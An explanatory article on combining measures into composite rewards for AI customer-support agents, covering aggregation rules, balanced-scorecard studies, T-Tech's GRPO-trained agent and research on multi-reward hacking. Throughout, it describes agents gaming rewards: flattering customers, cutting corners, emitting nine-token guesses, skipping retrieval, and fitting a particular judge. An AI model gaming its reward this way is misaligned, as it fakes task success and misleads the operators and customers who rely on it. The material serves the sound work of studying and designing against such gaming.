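- A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Here the weights are equal.
- A *product* multiplies the three scores together.
- A *minimum* takes the lowest of the three.
- A *threshold* rule rejects any policy with satisfaction below 0.7 or correct escalation below 0.9, then picks the cheapest of the rest.
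- A *gate* uses the weighted sum, but gives no credit for cheapness unless the policy meets both of those floors.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Fast closer | Careful agent | Over-escalator | Corner-cutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Threshold, then cheapness | rejected | 0.70 | rejected | 0.80 |
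| Gate | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Every rule ranks the careful agent first among the original three policies, and only the careful agent meets both floors. But when the corner-cutter is added, the minimum and the threshold rule both rank it above the careful agent. The minimum counts only an agent's weakest score, which for the careful agent is cheapness. The threshold rule gives no credit for exceeding a floor, so an agent can gain by lowering its service until it only just meets the floor.

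With a weighted sum, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Budde reports that Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who proposed a widely used set of business measures called the *balanced scorecard*, worried that an employee could be paid well under a weighted sum for meeting only some of the objectives. They suggested a threshold rule, under which an employee earns nothing without reaching minimum levels on a whole set of critical measures.

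Budde finds no theoretical support for Kaplan and Norton's concern if the measures are balanced in his sense and the weights are optimal. Any remaining mismatch between pay and performance would then come from luck. The support company's measures aren't balanced, because flattery raises satisfaction without changing anything else, so the concern does apply to it.

Multiplying the scores makes a very low score hard to offset. The over-escalator would gain only 0.004 by raising its satisfaction by 0.1, because its other scores are so low, whereas the fast closer would gain 0.07. Alibaba's pay rule for ordinary chats also used multiplication, taking the number of chats times a quality coefficient. The ranking under a product also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 0.2 to every satisfaction score could change that ranking, but it wouldn't change the ranking under a weighted sum.

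With floors, the problem is that a small measurement error can reverse the decision. Suppose the company has 100 ratings for each agent and the average has a standard error of 0.03. An agent whose true satisfaction is 0.73 would score below the 0.7 floor about one time in six. The company could collect more ratings or reduce the credit gradually near the floor.

The gate is probably the best of the five for this company. It stops an agent from making up for bad service with low costs, but still gives credit for service above the floor. However, like the weighted sum, the product and the minimum, it has the flaw of ranking the fast closer above the over-escalator, which costs less than half as much. If the company never found the careful agent or the corner-cutter, it would therefore choose the fast closer.

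### Setting the weights

The careful agent's lead under the weighted sum also depends on equal weights. Let w be the weight on cheapness, and split the rest equally between satisfaction and correct escalation. Those two scores average 0.905 for the careful agent and 0.625 for the fast closer, so the two policies tie when

0.70w + 0.905(1 − w) = 1.00w + 0.625(1 − w),

which gives w ≈ 0.48. If cost carries more weight than that, the fast closer wins. A weighted product, with the weights as exponents, isn't much safer, because the fast closer wins once w exceeds about 0.51. The gate keeps the fast closer out at any weight, but it prefers the corner-cutter to the careful agent once w exceeds about 0.49.

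These figures depend on the scales as well as the weights. Suppose the company gave 1 to the best of the original three policies on each component and 0 to the worst. The fast closer would then need w to exceed 0.69. If the company dropped the over-escalator from the trial, this threshold would fall to 0.50, even though the over-escalator could not have won. Scales with fixed end points avoid this problem.

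Equal weights treat the two kinds of escalation error very differently. If the agent makes one needless handover in 100 conversations, it loses 0.01 on cheapness and 0.01 on correct escalation. If it instead fails to hand over a customer who needs a human, it loses 0.01 on correct escalation but gains 0.01 on cheapness, so the composite changes only if satisfaction does. At the earlier prices, a missed handover costs the company $14 and a needless one $6, so the composite mainly penalizes the less serious error.

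One way to avoid this is to set the weights in money:

total cost = $0.50 × conversations + $6 × escalations + $20 × unsolved problems.

This is also a weighted sum, but the weights are prices, so the company doesn't need to convert anything to a scale from 0 to 1. The careful agent ranks first, followed by the corner-cutter, the over-escalator and the fast closer, which is the order the company would want. Managers can check a price against evidence, for example by comparing how many customers leave after an unsolved problem and after a solved one. It is much harder to know what evidence would support a weight of 0.35 on satisfaction.

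The company doesn't need to know these prices exactly. Even with the corner-cutter included, the careful agent is the cheapest as long as an unsolved problem costs between $6 and $72. If the company adds a separate price for low satisfaction, it should check for double counting, because the $20 already includes lost customers.

Pricing outcomes in money can hide rare, large losses. An average loss of $20 per customer could mean that 99 customers cost the company $5 each and one costs it $1,505, and an agent scored by the average has no reason to take more care with that one. The company's accounts also leave out losses that fall only on the customer. A customer who spends an afternoon chasing a refund but can't easily switch to a competitor may cost the company almost nothing.

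A price also implies that large enough savings could justify any failure. The company may not want its agent to make that trade when a customer reports a dangerous product or has a legal right to a refund. A minimum standard would make more sense for these cases, with prices used for the rest.

### Scoring deliberately bad policies

Before using the composite, the company can test it on agents it knows are bad. It might write one that closes every conversation after the first reply, one that hands every customer over to a human, and one that gives every customer a warm apology and a compliment, then closes the conversation without solving the problem. These agents take little time to build, and the company can run them on recorded or simulated conversations so no real customer has to deal with them.

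| Policy (illustrative figures) | Satisfaction | Cheapness | Correct escalation | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Escalate everything | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Flatter everyone | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Careful agent | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A composite measure fails if any bad policy scores higher than an acceptable one. The weighted sum fails here because the flatterer scores slightly higher than the careful agent. The flatterer would also score higher under a product, and the two would tie under the minimum. Under the weighted sum, the flatterer needs an average rating of only about 4.25 out of 5 to score higher, which seems plausible if customers rate the conversation as soon as it ends.

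The gate passes the test only because it sets a floor on correct escalation. That floor depends on the company knowing which customers needed a human, so labeling errors could let the flatterer pass. Asking customers for the rating a week later would address the cause more directly. If that lowered the flatterer's satisfaction score to 0.40, its weighted sum would fall to 0.70.

The composite must pass this test, but it could still be gamed if it does. Simulated customers may respond to flattery differently from real ones, and the test covers only exploits that somebody has thought of. The corner-cutter is also harder to anticipate than any of these three policies, because it does most of the job properly. The company can look for similar policies by briefly training an agent on the composite and reading the conversations that score highest.

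### What happened when firms used scorecards

Companies have combined measures for human workers for decades. Kaplan and Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992 to show managers whether an improvement in one area had made another worse. The scorecard groups measures into finance, customers, internal processes, and innovation and learning. In an interview that Meyer quotes, Kaplan said that firms should hesitate to link the scorecard to pay, and might use the measures for up to a year before trusting them enough to do so.

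The evidence that scorecards improve results is mixed. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms using the balanced scorecard process were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but the process had almost no association with economic performance. It also found that firms that made more use of a broad set of measures than similar firms had higher stock returns. These are correlations, and well-run firms may simply measure more. A later literature review by Albertsen and Lueg (2014) concluded that the relevance of the balanced scorecard remained unproven.

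In 2003, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer published a more detailed study of a large international retail bank that used a scorecard to set bonuses. The bank let supervisors decide how much weight to give each measure. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, supervisors could ignore measures on the scorecard, include factors that weren't on it, and change their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

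The supervisors gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones, which largely defeated the purpose of a balanced scorecard. They also didn't give more weight to the non-financial measures that better predicted financial results. This was only one bank, but it gives some reason to doubt that experienced managers will choose sensible weights by judgement alone. A support company could have the same problem if it asked a person or a language model for an overall impression of each conversation, because the weights would be unstated and might change from week to week.

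Meyer, who co-wrote the bank study, argues that if a firm combines measures by formula, people will game the formula, but if it combines them by judgement, people won't understand how their performance affects their pay.

Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a firm that did use a formula. A distributor of plumbing and heating products had paid its British branches a bonus based on profit. Its managers worried that branches were competing with each other for customers and neglecting work that would bring benefits later. In August 2002, one division switched to a scorecard with 17 measures, while another kept the old scheme.

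Each month, a branch got 3 points for every measure graded green, 1.5 for amber and none for red. Each point was worth £1 to every member of staff, so a worker could earn at most an extra £51 a month, or about 5% of a typical salary. The score was an equally weighted sum, with two thresholds for each measure.

Griffith and Neely matched each branch in the first division with the nearest one in the second, on average 4.5 kilometres away. In their simplest comparison, the scorecard raised sales by about £4,500 per branch per month. But labour, transport and other costs rose by at least as much, so trading profits didn't increase and later fell. The firm hadn't chosen the divisions at random, and it had changed the branches' information as well as their incentives, so the result can't be attributed to the formula alone.

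The measures seem to have been reasonable. Branches that earned more of the non-financial points also made higher profits, though this may partly be because good managers did well on both. The equal weights may have been a bigger problem, because staff earned as much for improving an easy measure as for improving one that mattered more. One branch manager said of the grades, "I knew which ones I could influence easily". He worked on those and left the ones he couldn't change.

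## A composite reward in a deployed support agent

T-Tech uses an AI agent to answer bank customers' questions about a referral programme, which pays bonuses for inviting friends. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the agent on a composite reward and tested it on live customers. They explain which failure led them to add each part of the reward, and report one version that looked better in tests but did worse with customers.

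The agent reads the conversation, looks up the customer's records and the programme's rules, and chooses one of four outcomes. It can answer, ask a clarifying question, hand the customer to a human operator, or exit. It exits when the customer has changed the subject or made no usable request, and the conversation then returns to the general support system. Its tools only retrieve information, so it can't pay a bonus or correct an application.

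T-Tech's operators can see records that the agent can't, so an agent trained to copy their past replies would learn to state things it couldn't verify. An AI checker compared 8,680 factual claims in these replies with the agent's sources and found full support for only 74.8%. The true share may be higher, because in a test on 100 examples about a third of the gaps the checker reported were false alarms. The researchers therefore kept only the verified claims and used them as a list of what a good answer should mention.

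### How GRPO trains the agent

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less compute. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the agent, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Both methods limit how much one update can change the agent.

T-Tech trained its agent for 40 steps. At each step, the agent attempted 256 past conversations eight times each, using recorded customer data.

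*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to questions where the rewards are nearly equal. Suppose seven answers earn 0.60 and the eighth earns 0.62. After the division, the eighth has an advantage of +2.6, exactly as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. T-Tech leaves out the division, so

advantage = answer's reward − group's average reward,

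and the eighth answer gets only +0.0175. This is a sensible choice for a composite reward, because AI judges score most of its parts and a difference of 0.02 may be noise. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe a third variant that discards any group whose answers all earn the same reward.

T-Tech's judge scores the main parts of the reward by comparing all eight answers side by side, a method taken from OpenPipe's *RULER*. OpenPipe argues that a model can rank answers more easily than it can score each one alone, and that GRPO needs only relative scores. The second point doesn't fully apply to T-Tech's reward, which multiplies some scores together. If the judge scored one component more leniently, another could count for more.

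### The failure behind each term

The reward is based mainly on two scores. *Precision* (p) measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. *Coverage* (c) measures how fully the answer includes the operator's verified claims.

Stoianov and colleagues compared rewards on 500 conversations that T-Tech's old bot had passed to a human. An AI judge flagged answers that made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. Another judge measured *intent match*, the share of outcomes that addressed what the customer needed. An agent can lower its share of flagged answers by answering only easy questions, so the researchers also recorded how often it answered.

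| Reward | Flagged, as a share of answers | Intent match | Conversations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Add a retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Add a rule penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Replace the harmonic mean with a core that favours precision | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
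| Replace the rule penalty with specific checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Add length and format penalties (final version) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding precision alone gave the agent no reason to include anything it could leave out. Stoianov and colleagues describe the result as evasive. The agent still answered more than three quarters of the conversations, so much of the evasion must have been answers that missed what the customer needed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found a related problem with a reward for factual precision. Precision rose by 24.7 points and the answers became more detailed, but they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. These effects may depend on the training set-up. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a factuality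 reward on a smaller budget, in which precision rose only about a tenth as much as in the published results and the answers lost detail.

**Coverage alone** rewarded the agent for repeating the operator's claims and did not penalize false additions, and the judge flagged 76.7% of its answers. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with medical questions. A model rewarded for covering a checklist wrote longer answers with more errors, and won only 10.6% of comparisons with the model it started from. Rewarding the harmonic mean of coverage and precision instead raised the win rate to 68.0%. The paper's precision measure also required each sentence to be necessary, which T-Tech's did not.

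The harmonic mean, 2pc/(p + c), is low if either score is low. With this reward, T-Tech's agent nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base, which holds the programme's written rules, and relied on memorised patterns instead. The reward probably allowed this because coverage measures whether a claim matches the operator's, not where the agent got it.

**The retrieval bonus** added 0.2pq to the reward, where q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved. Multiplying by p means the agent gains little by looking something up and then ignoring it. The flagged share fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but the agent also answered fewer conversations. Doubling the coefficient to 0.4 raised the flagged share to 30.7%, probably because the reward is capped at 1. An agent that retrieves every relevant section and has equal precision and coverage reaches the cap when both are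 0.83 with the smaller bonus, but when both are only 0.71 with the larger one. Improving the answer beyond that point doesn't increase the reward.

**The rule penalty** applied to true statements that the agent shouldn't have made. For example, the agent's tools may show the bonus due to the person who sent an invitation, but the agent must not reveal that bonus to the invited friend. A judge gave each answer a compliance score g between 0 and 1, and the reward was multiplied by 0.4 + 0.6g.

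The new core, p(0.3 + 0.7c), strengthened the incentive for precision. The old core, a harmonic mean, gave nothing to an answer that covered none of the operator's claims, however accurate it was. At a precision of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.2, a small gain in precision raises the new core about 3.5 times as much as the old one.

The specific checks came from human assessors, who commented on 674 of the agent's answers. The researchers turned recurring complaints into 14 checks, such as whether the agent explained a delayed payment properly. They kept the ten that flagged the agent in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human operators. They also added a penalty for missing the customer's intent. Together, these changes raised intent match by 10 points, but their separate effects can't be determined from the experiment.

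These scores apply to text, so the reward had separate rules for handoffs and exits from the first designs. A handoff earned zero unless the customer's last message contained words used to request a human, or the question needed nothing from the knowledge base and none of the eight attempts looked up the customer's records. In the final version, even an eligible handoff earned less if another attempt produced a higher-scoring answer.

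These conditions stop the agent from handing off every hard question, but they are a crude test of who needs a human. A customer whose bonus needs a manual correction might not ask for a person, and then a single attempt that looks up their records makes every handoff in the group worthless. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier T-Tech system that was closer to the threshold rule for escalation explained above. In that system, a separate model estimated how likely each important action was to be correct, and a human took over if the estimate was too low.

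### The final reward, with an example

The final formula is

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c′) + 0.2pq) × (0.4 + 0.6(1 − v)) × t.

Here s is how badly the answer misses the customer's intent, from 0 to 1, and c′ is the smaller of c and 1 − s. An answer therefore can't earn full coverage by repeating the operator's facts if it misses what the customer wanted. The severity of rule violations is v = min(1, b + 0.15s), where b is the sum of the weights, each between 0.1 and 0.5, of the checks the answer fails. The last factor, t, is 1 unless the agent writes too much or produces a malformed result. Slightly different rules apply when the operator's reply has no verified claims, or when the agent honestly refuses a request it can't answer.

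Suppose a customer asks why a referral bonus hasn't arrived (all the scores here are invented). The agent's answer has a precision of 0.8 because one claim lacks support, and a coverage of 0.75 because it leaves out one of the operator's four verified claims. The agent read one of two relevant sections, so q = 0.5. It slightly misses the customer's intent, so s = 0.2, and it fails one check with a weight of 0.3. Its length and format are fine. Then:

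- c′ = min(0.75, 0.8) = 0.75
- core and bonus = 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.525) + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.74
- v = 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.33
- R = 0.74 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67) × 1 ≈ 0.59

The table gives the reward if the agent corrects one fault and everything else stays the same.

| Correction (illustrative figures) | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Remove the unsupported claim | 0.74 |
| Pass the failed check | 0.73 |
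| Read the other relevant section | 0.66 |
| Include the operator's fourth claim | 0.62 |

Removing the unsupported claim is the most valuable correction. Handing this customer to an operator would earn zero unless they had asked for one, because the question requires the knowledge base.

The rule penalty is fairly mild. An otherwise perfect answer that reveals someone else's bonus fails a check with the maximum weight of 0.5 but still earns 0.7, which is more than the harmless answer in the example earns. Training should still discourage the disclosure if another attempt gives the same answer without it, but good coverage can offset a breach of privacy under this formula.

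### A style score that failed on live traffic

Stoianov and colleagues also tried to reward answers that resembled those of good operators. They sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and wrote a template for each, with the expected steps, level of detail and tone. In the reward, they replaced coverage with a blend of 70% style and 30% intent, and kept the harmonic mean and the general rule penalty.

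The new, style-based version looked better by its own standard. An AI judge using the templates as a guide preferred its answers to the final version's in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. The judge seemed reasonable, since it had agreed fairly well with human annotators on 1,500 pairs of answers.

T-Tech then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems for nine days. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a version of the agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5's conversations, after the researchers had removed those with flagged answers. Experts reviewed 800 conversations for each of the three versions T-Tech had trained.

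| System | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer, compared with the old bot | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | – | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
| Imitation-trained | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Style-based reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The style-based version closed the fewest conversations of the three and saved much less of the operators' time. A company choosing between the two rewards by the judge's preference would have picked the worse one.

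It is less clear that style itself was to blame. The style-based version also lacked the new core and the specific checks, and in the offline test the judge flagged 23.5% of its answers, compared with 8.6% for the final version. Customers may have asked for an operator because the answers were wrong, however well they followed the template.

The table also shows that most of the gain over the old bot came from replacing its fixed menu of scenarios with a language model, since imitation alone raised closure by almost 19 points. The final reward added about two more points, but its clearer advantage was accuracy. Experts found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final version's answers, compared with 5.0% for the imitation-trained version. The experts' finding is more convincing than the offline results, because GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and the offline test, and the agent could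 have learned to suit that particular judge. Three other AI judges also ranked the final version above the imitation-trained one, although they disagreed widely about how many answers to flag.

### The eight-day trial

T-Tech next compared the final version with the old bot in a larger randomised test, with about 17,500 conversations for each.

| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
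| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| At least one error, in expert review | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. In a separate review of 722 segments of the new agent's conversations, experts found critical errors in 0.7%, well below T-Tech's limit of 5%. The reviewers didn't know which system they were assessing, but an error counted only if at least three of five reviewers put it in the same category. The study gives no critical-error rate for the old bot. All three trained versions had met the 5% limit, so it didn't help T-Tech choose between them.

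The fall in repeat contact is the best evidence that the agent didn't raise closure just by sending customers away. But closure was the headline measure, and it overstates how many problems the agent solved. If the closure rate (80.8%) and the repeat contact rate (39.8%) cover the same conversations, at least 20.6% of the new agent's conversations closed without an operator and led to another contact within five days (80.8 + 39.8 − 100). Some of these customers may have had a new question. The share of conversations that close without an operator and lead to no further contact would be a more informative headline measure.

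The result also depends on when a silent customer's conversation counts as closed. Borovkov and colleagues' earlier system counted a session as automated if the customer didn't reply within a time limit, and treated any later message as a new session. If T-Tech used the same rule here, customers who gave up would have raised the closure rate.

Intent match is another reason for caution, because it was lower for the final version (71.5%) than for the imitation-trained one (80.4%). A later sample of 500 conversations showed a similar gap. Yet the final version closed slightly more conversations. Intent match may be a poor guide to whether an answer helps, or closure may miss some failures that intent match detects. T-Tech would need to compare repeat contact between the two versions to find out, but it published those figures only for the final version and the old bot.

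### Different measures for training and for choosing

T-Tech trained the agent with a reward that scored individual answers, using precision, coverage, retrieval and rules. The reward didn't include closure, repeat contact or satisfaction. T-Tech then shortlisted versions by flagged answers, intent match and answer rate, and chose between them by closure, operator time and critical errors on live traffic. After launch, it monitored closure, satisfaction and errors.

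This separation probably reduced gaming. Training didn't use whether a conversation closed, so it couldn't directly reinforce tricks for ending one. Closure affected the agent only when T-Tech chose between a few candidates, which applies much less optimisation pressure than thousands of training attempts. Some indirect pressure remained, because the reward strongly favoured answers over handoffs. In the offline test, the final version answered 88.9% of conversations, leaving 11.1% for handoffs, exits and clarifying questions combined. The imitation-trained version handed off 11.0% and exited another 22.9%. The study doesn't establish how many customers needed a human, so we can't tell which version escalated more correctly.

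Satisfaction also didn't directly influence training. Its small fall during the trial wasn't statistically significant, and only about 9% of the new agent's conversations received a rating. Over four weeks of monitoring after launch, weekly closure ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%, while average satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10, about 0.3 points below its level in the trial. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers may have changed. The eight-day trial covered a single referral programme in one language, and there was no comparison group after launch to show whether the agent had caused the lower satisfaction.

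## How combining measures can itself produce gaming

Many composite rewards add their components. A sum can produce gaming even if every component measures something a company wants, because one component is often much easier to earn than another. T-Tech's reward instead multiplies most of its components, so an answer whose claims have no support earns nothing.

Suppose a support agent earns 1 point for solving a customer's problem and 1 point for keeping the conversation short. If the agent investigates a difficult billing problem, it has a 60% chance of success, but the conversation will be long, so it earns 0.6 points on average. If it sends a link and closes the conversation, it always earns 1 point for brevity. Training will favour sending the link because the agent scores higher by meeting only the easy component.

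*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure as a case where the policy that scores highest on the combined reward has a lower true value than some other policy. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, effort moves away from tasks the employer can't measure, but here the company measures both tasks and effort still moves away from one of them.

### A model with a hard component and an easy one

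Li and colleagues analyse two components, each of which an agent either earns or doesn't. The *primary* component is what the designer mainly wants, such as a correct answer. The *auxiliary* component is an extra, such as a short answer.

| Action | Chance of earning the primary component | Chance of earning the auxiliary component |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the auxiliary component | η | 1 |
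| Pursue the primary component | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

Here η is the chance that a response earns both components, and ρ is the chance that an agent pursuing the primary component earns it in the remaining cases. An agent can always earn the auxiliary component by pursuing it, but sometimes fails to earn the primary one.

An aggregation rule is *symmetric* if swapping the two components' scores never changes the result, as with an equally weighted sum. Let f₁ be the reward for earning exactly one component and f₀ the reward for earning neither. On average, pursuing the auxiliary component then earns more than pursuing the primary one by

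(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f₁ − f₀).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the rule gives more points for one component than for none. If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the rule is a simple sum, the agent scores 1.10 points by pursuing the auxiliary component and 1.01 by pursuing the primary one.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO training under any such rule converges on the auxiliary component, regardless of the agent's initial behavior. In one calculation with these values of η and ρ, the agent starts with a 45% chance of pursuing the primary component and a 5% chance of pursuing the auxiliary component. Its true reward rises at first, as useless behavior becomes less frequent, and then falls. After about 10,000 updates, the agent pursues the auxiliary component 99% of the time.

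This outcome is gaming only if the agent has settled on the worse policy. If the designer values the primary component at w_P and the auxiliary one at a smaller amount w_A, that requires ρ × w_P to be greater than w_A. In the billing example, ρ is 0.6, so sending the link is gaming only if the designer values a short conversation at less than 60% of a solved problem.

The theorem describes only the average update, so it leaves out the randomness of real training. It also doesn't cover rewards that take the minimum or the product of the components, because these give no reward for achieving one component alone.

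### What happened in training

Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems. The primary component measured whether the final answer was correct, and the auxiliary one measured whether the answer was shorter than 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on problems not used in training. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

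| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated rule | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The untrained model probably scored so low because its answers often hit a 512-token limit. Training on correctness alone taught it to solve far more problems within the limit. When trained on the sum, it learned to write about nine tokens, which is enough for a guess but not for any reasoning.

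The last column shows that the gated rule produced more answers that were both correct and short than the sum did, without giving up reasoning. The sum still produced more of these answers than training on correctness alone, so a designer who had no use for long answers might prefer the sum to correctness alone.

The minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it failed just as badly, probably because it also gives no reward for a long correct one. Early in training, nearly every correct answer was too long, so careful reasoning received almost no reward, while a bare guess was right about a fifth of the time.

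In another test, the researchers rewarded a useless behaviour, giving any negative final answer credit even though only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Trained on the sum of the rewards, Qwen3-4B made almost all its answers negative, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. On programming problems, summing a reward for passing tests and a reward for speed lowered pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, because the model wrote fast programs that were wrong.

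The damage may also be hard to reverse. One rule reduced the weight on brevity once more than half the answers were short. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving only the reward for correctness. The model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222, presumably because it had stopped producing the longer answers that training would have needed to reinforce.

### Why a small weight may not protect the hard component

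Giving the easy component a small weight can fail to prevent gaming under GRPO, because the algorithm divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard question. None is correct and one is brief. If brevity has a weight of w, the brief answer earns w and the others earn 0. The group's average is w/8 and its standard deviation is w√7/8, so the brief answer's advantage is

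(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The weight on brevity cancels out, so a weight of 0.001 encourages brevity here as strongly as a weight of 1. If one of the other seven answers had been correct, with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the correct answer would have had an advantage of +2.63 and the brief one −0.08. A small weight therefore limits the incentive to be brief on questions the model sometimes gets right, but not on those it always gets wrong.

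Li and colleagues used their model to calculate the largest safe weight on the auxiliary component when no response can earn both components. The table gives this weight as a fraction of the weight on the primary component, for groups of eight.

| Chance of earning the primary component (ρ) | GRPO, agent at first favours the primary component | GRPO, agent at first favours the auxiliary component | No division by the spread |
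|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | any below 1 | any below 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | none found | 0.3 |

A single weight has to suit every question in the training set, including the hardest. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed in three of the four mathematics settings. They worked only when Qwen3-4B trained on correctness and negative answers, where pass@4 was 0.616. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters collapsed in that setting at every weight tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, although lower weights delayed the collapse.

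T-Tech's version of GRPO leaves out the division. The brief answer's advantage is then 7/8 of w, so a small weight does reduce it. Judging by the last column, leaving out the division seems to help most on hard questions. If the model succeeds only 30% of the time, any relative weight below 0.3 is safe without the division, compared with 0.21 at best with it. If the model usually succeeds, the limit is slightly lower without the division. In the experiments, an equally weighted sum still did poorly without the division, reaching a pass@4 of 0.212. Li and colleagues didn't test a small weight without the division.

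### Paying for the easy component only after the hard one

Li and colleagues propose *trust-anchored gating*, which gives no credit for the auxiliary component unless the response has earned the primary one. With each component scored 0 or 1, the reward is

primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ).

The number λ sets how much the auxiliary component matters. In the experiments, λ was 1, so a wrong answer earned 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. In the group of eight above, every answer would earn 0, so the brief one would have no advantage.

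In the two-component model, the gated rule provably makes training converge on the primary component from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as the agent can sometimes succeed. Results for Qwen3-4B came fairly close to this. Pass@4 was 0.581, about five points below training on correctness alone, and the answers were 44% shorter. With three components (correctness, brevity and negative answers), the gated rule kept 90% of the accuracy from training on correctness alone, while summing the components kept about 5%.

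The guarantee assumes that an agent pursuing correctness is just as likely to earn both components as one pursuing brevity. But in practice, an agent that reasons at length may earn both less often than one that guesses. If λ is very large, a long correct answer earns almost nothing, and the gated rule becomes nearly the same as the minimum, which failed. A designer should therefore keep λ modest, even though the theorem allows any positive value.

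The rule also needs one primary component, and Li and colleagues leave cases with several to future work. For designers who don't know which component to choose, they suggest training briefly on each one alone and picking the one that changes the model least, since a shortcut usually involves behaviour the original model almost never showed. This method picked correctness in every setting, and the auxiliary component changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a component matches the true objective. For example, a reward for politeness might barely change a model that is already polite.

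### Similar failures with three and five components

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of failure with an equally weighted sum of three rewards for mathematics answers, covering accuracy, correct format and controlled length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2 points, whereas a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted scores 1. As such wrong answers became common, the groups contained fewer correct answers for training to reinforce.

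These are the average scores on three sets of test problems for another version of Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal sum | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

A company that compared these models by the average of the three components would choose the one trained on the equal sum, even though its accuracy is 18 points lower than before training.

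Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adapt the weights during training, raising the weight of a component that lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. Fixing the weight of accuracy at twice that of each other component raised accuracy only to 45.9, still below the untrained model. By default, though, the adaptive method doesn't distinguish a component that matters from one that is merely hard to improve. In mathematics, accuracy both mattered and was hard to improve. Neither this paper nor *Multi-Reward Hacking* tested the other's remedy.

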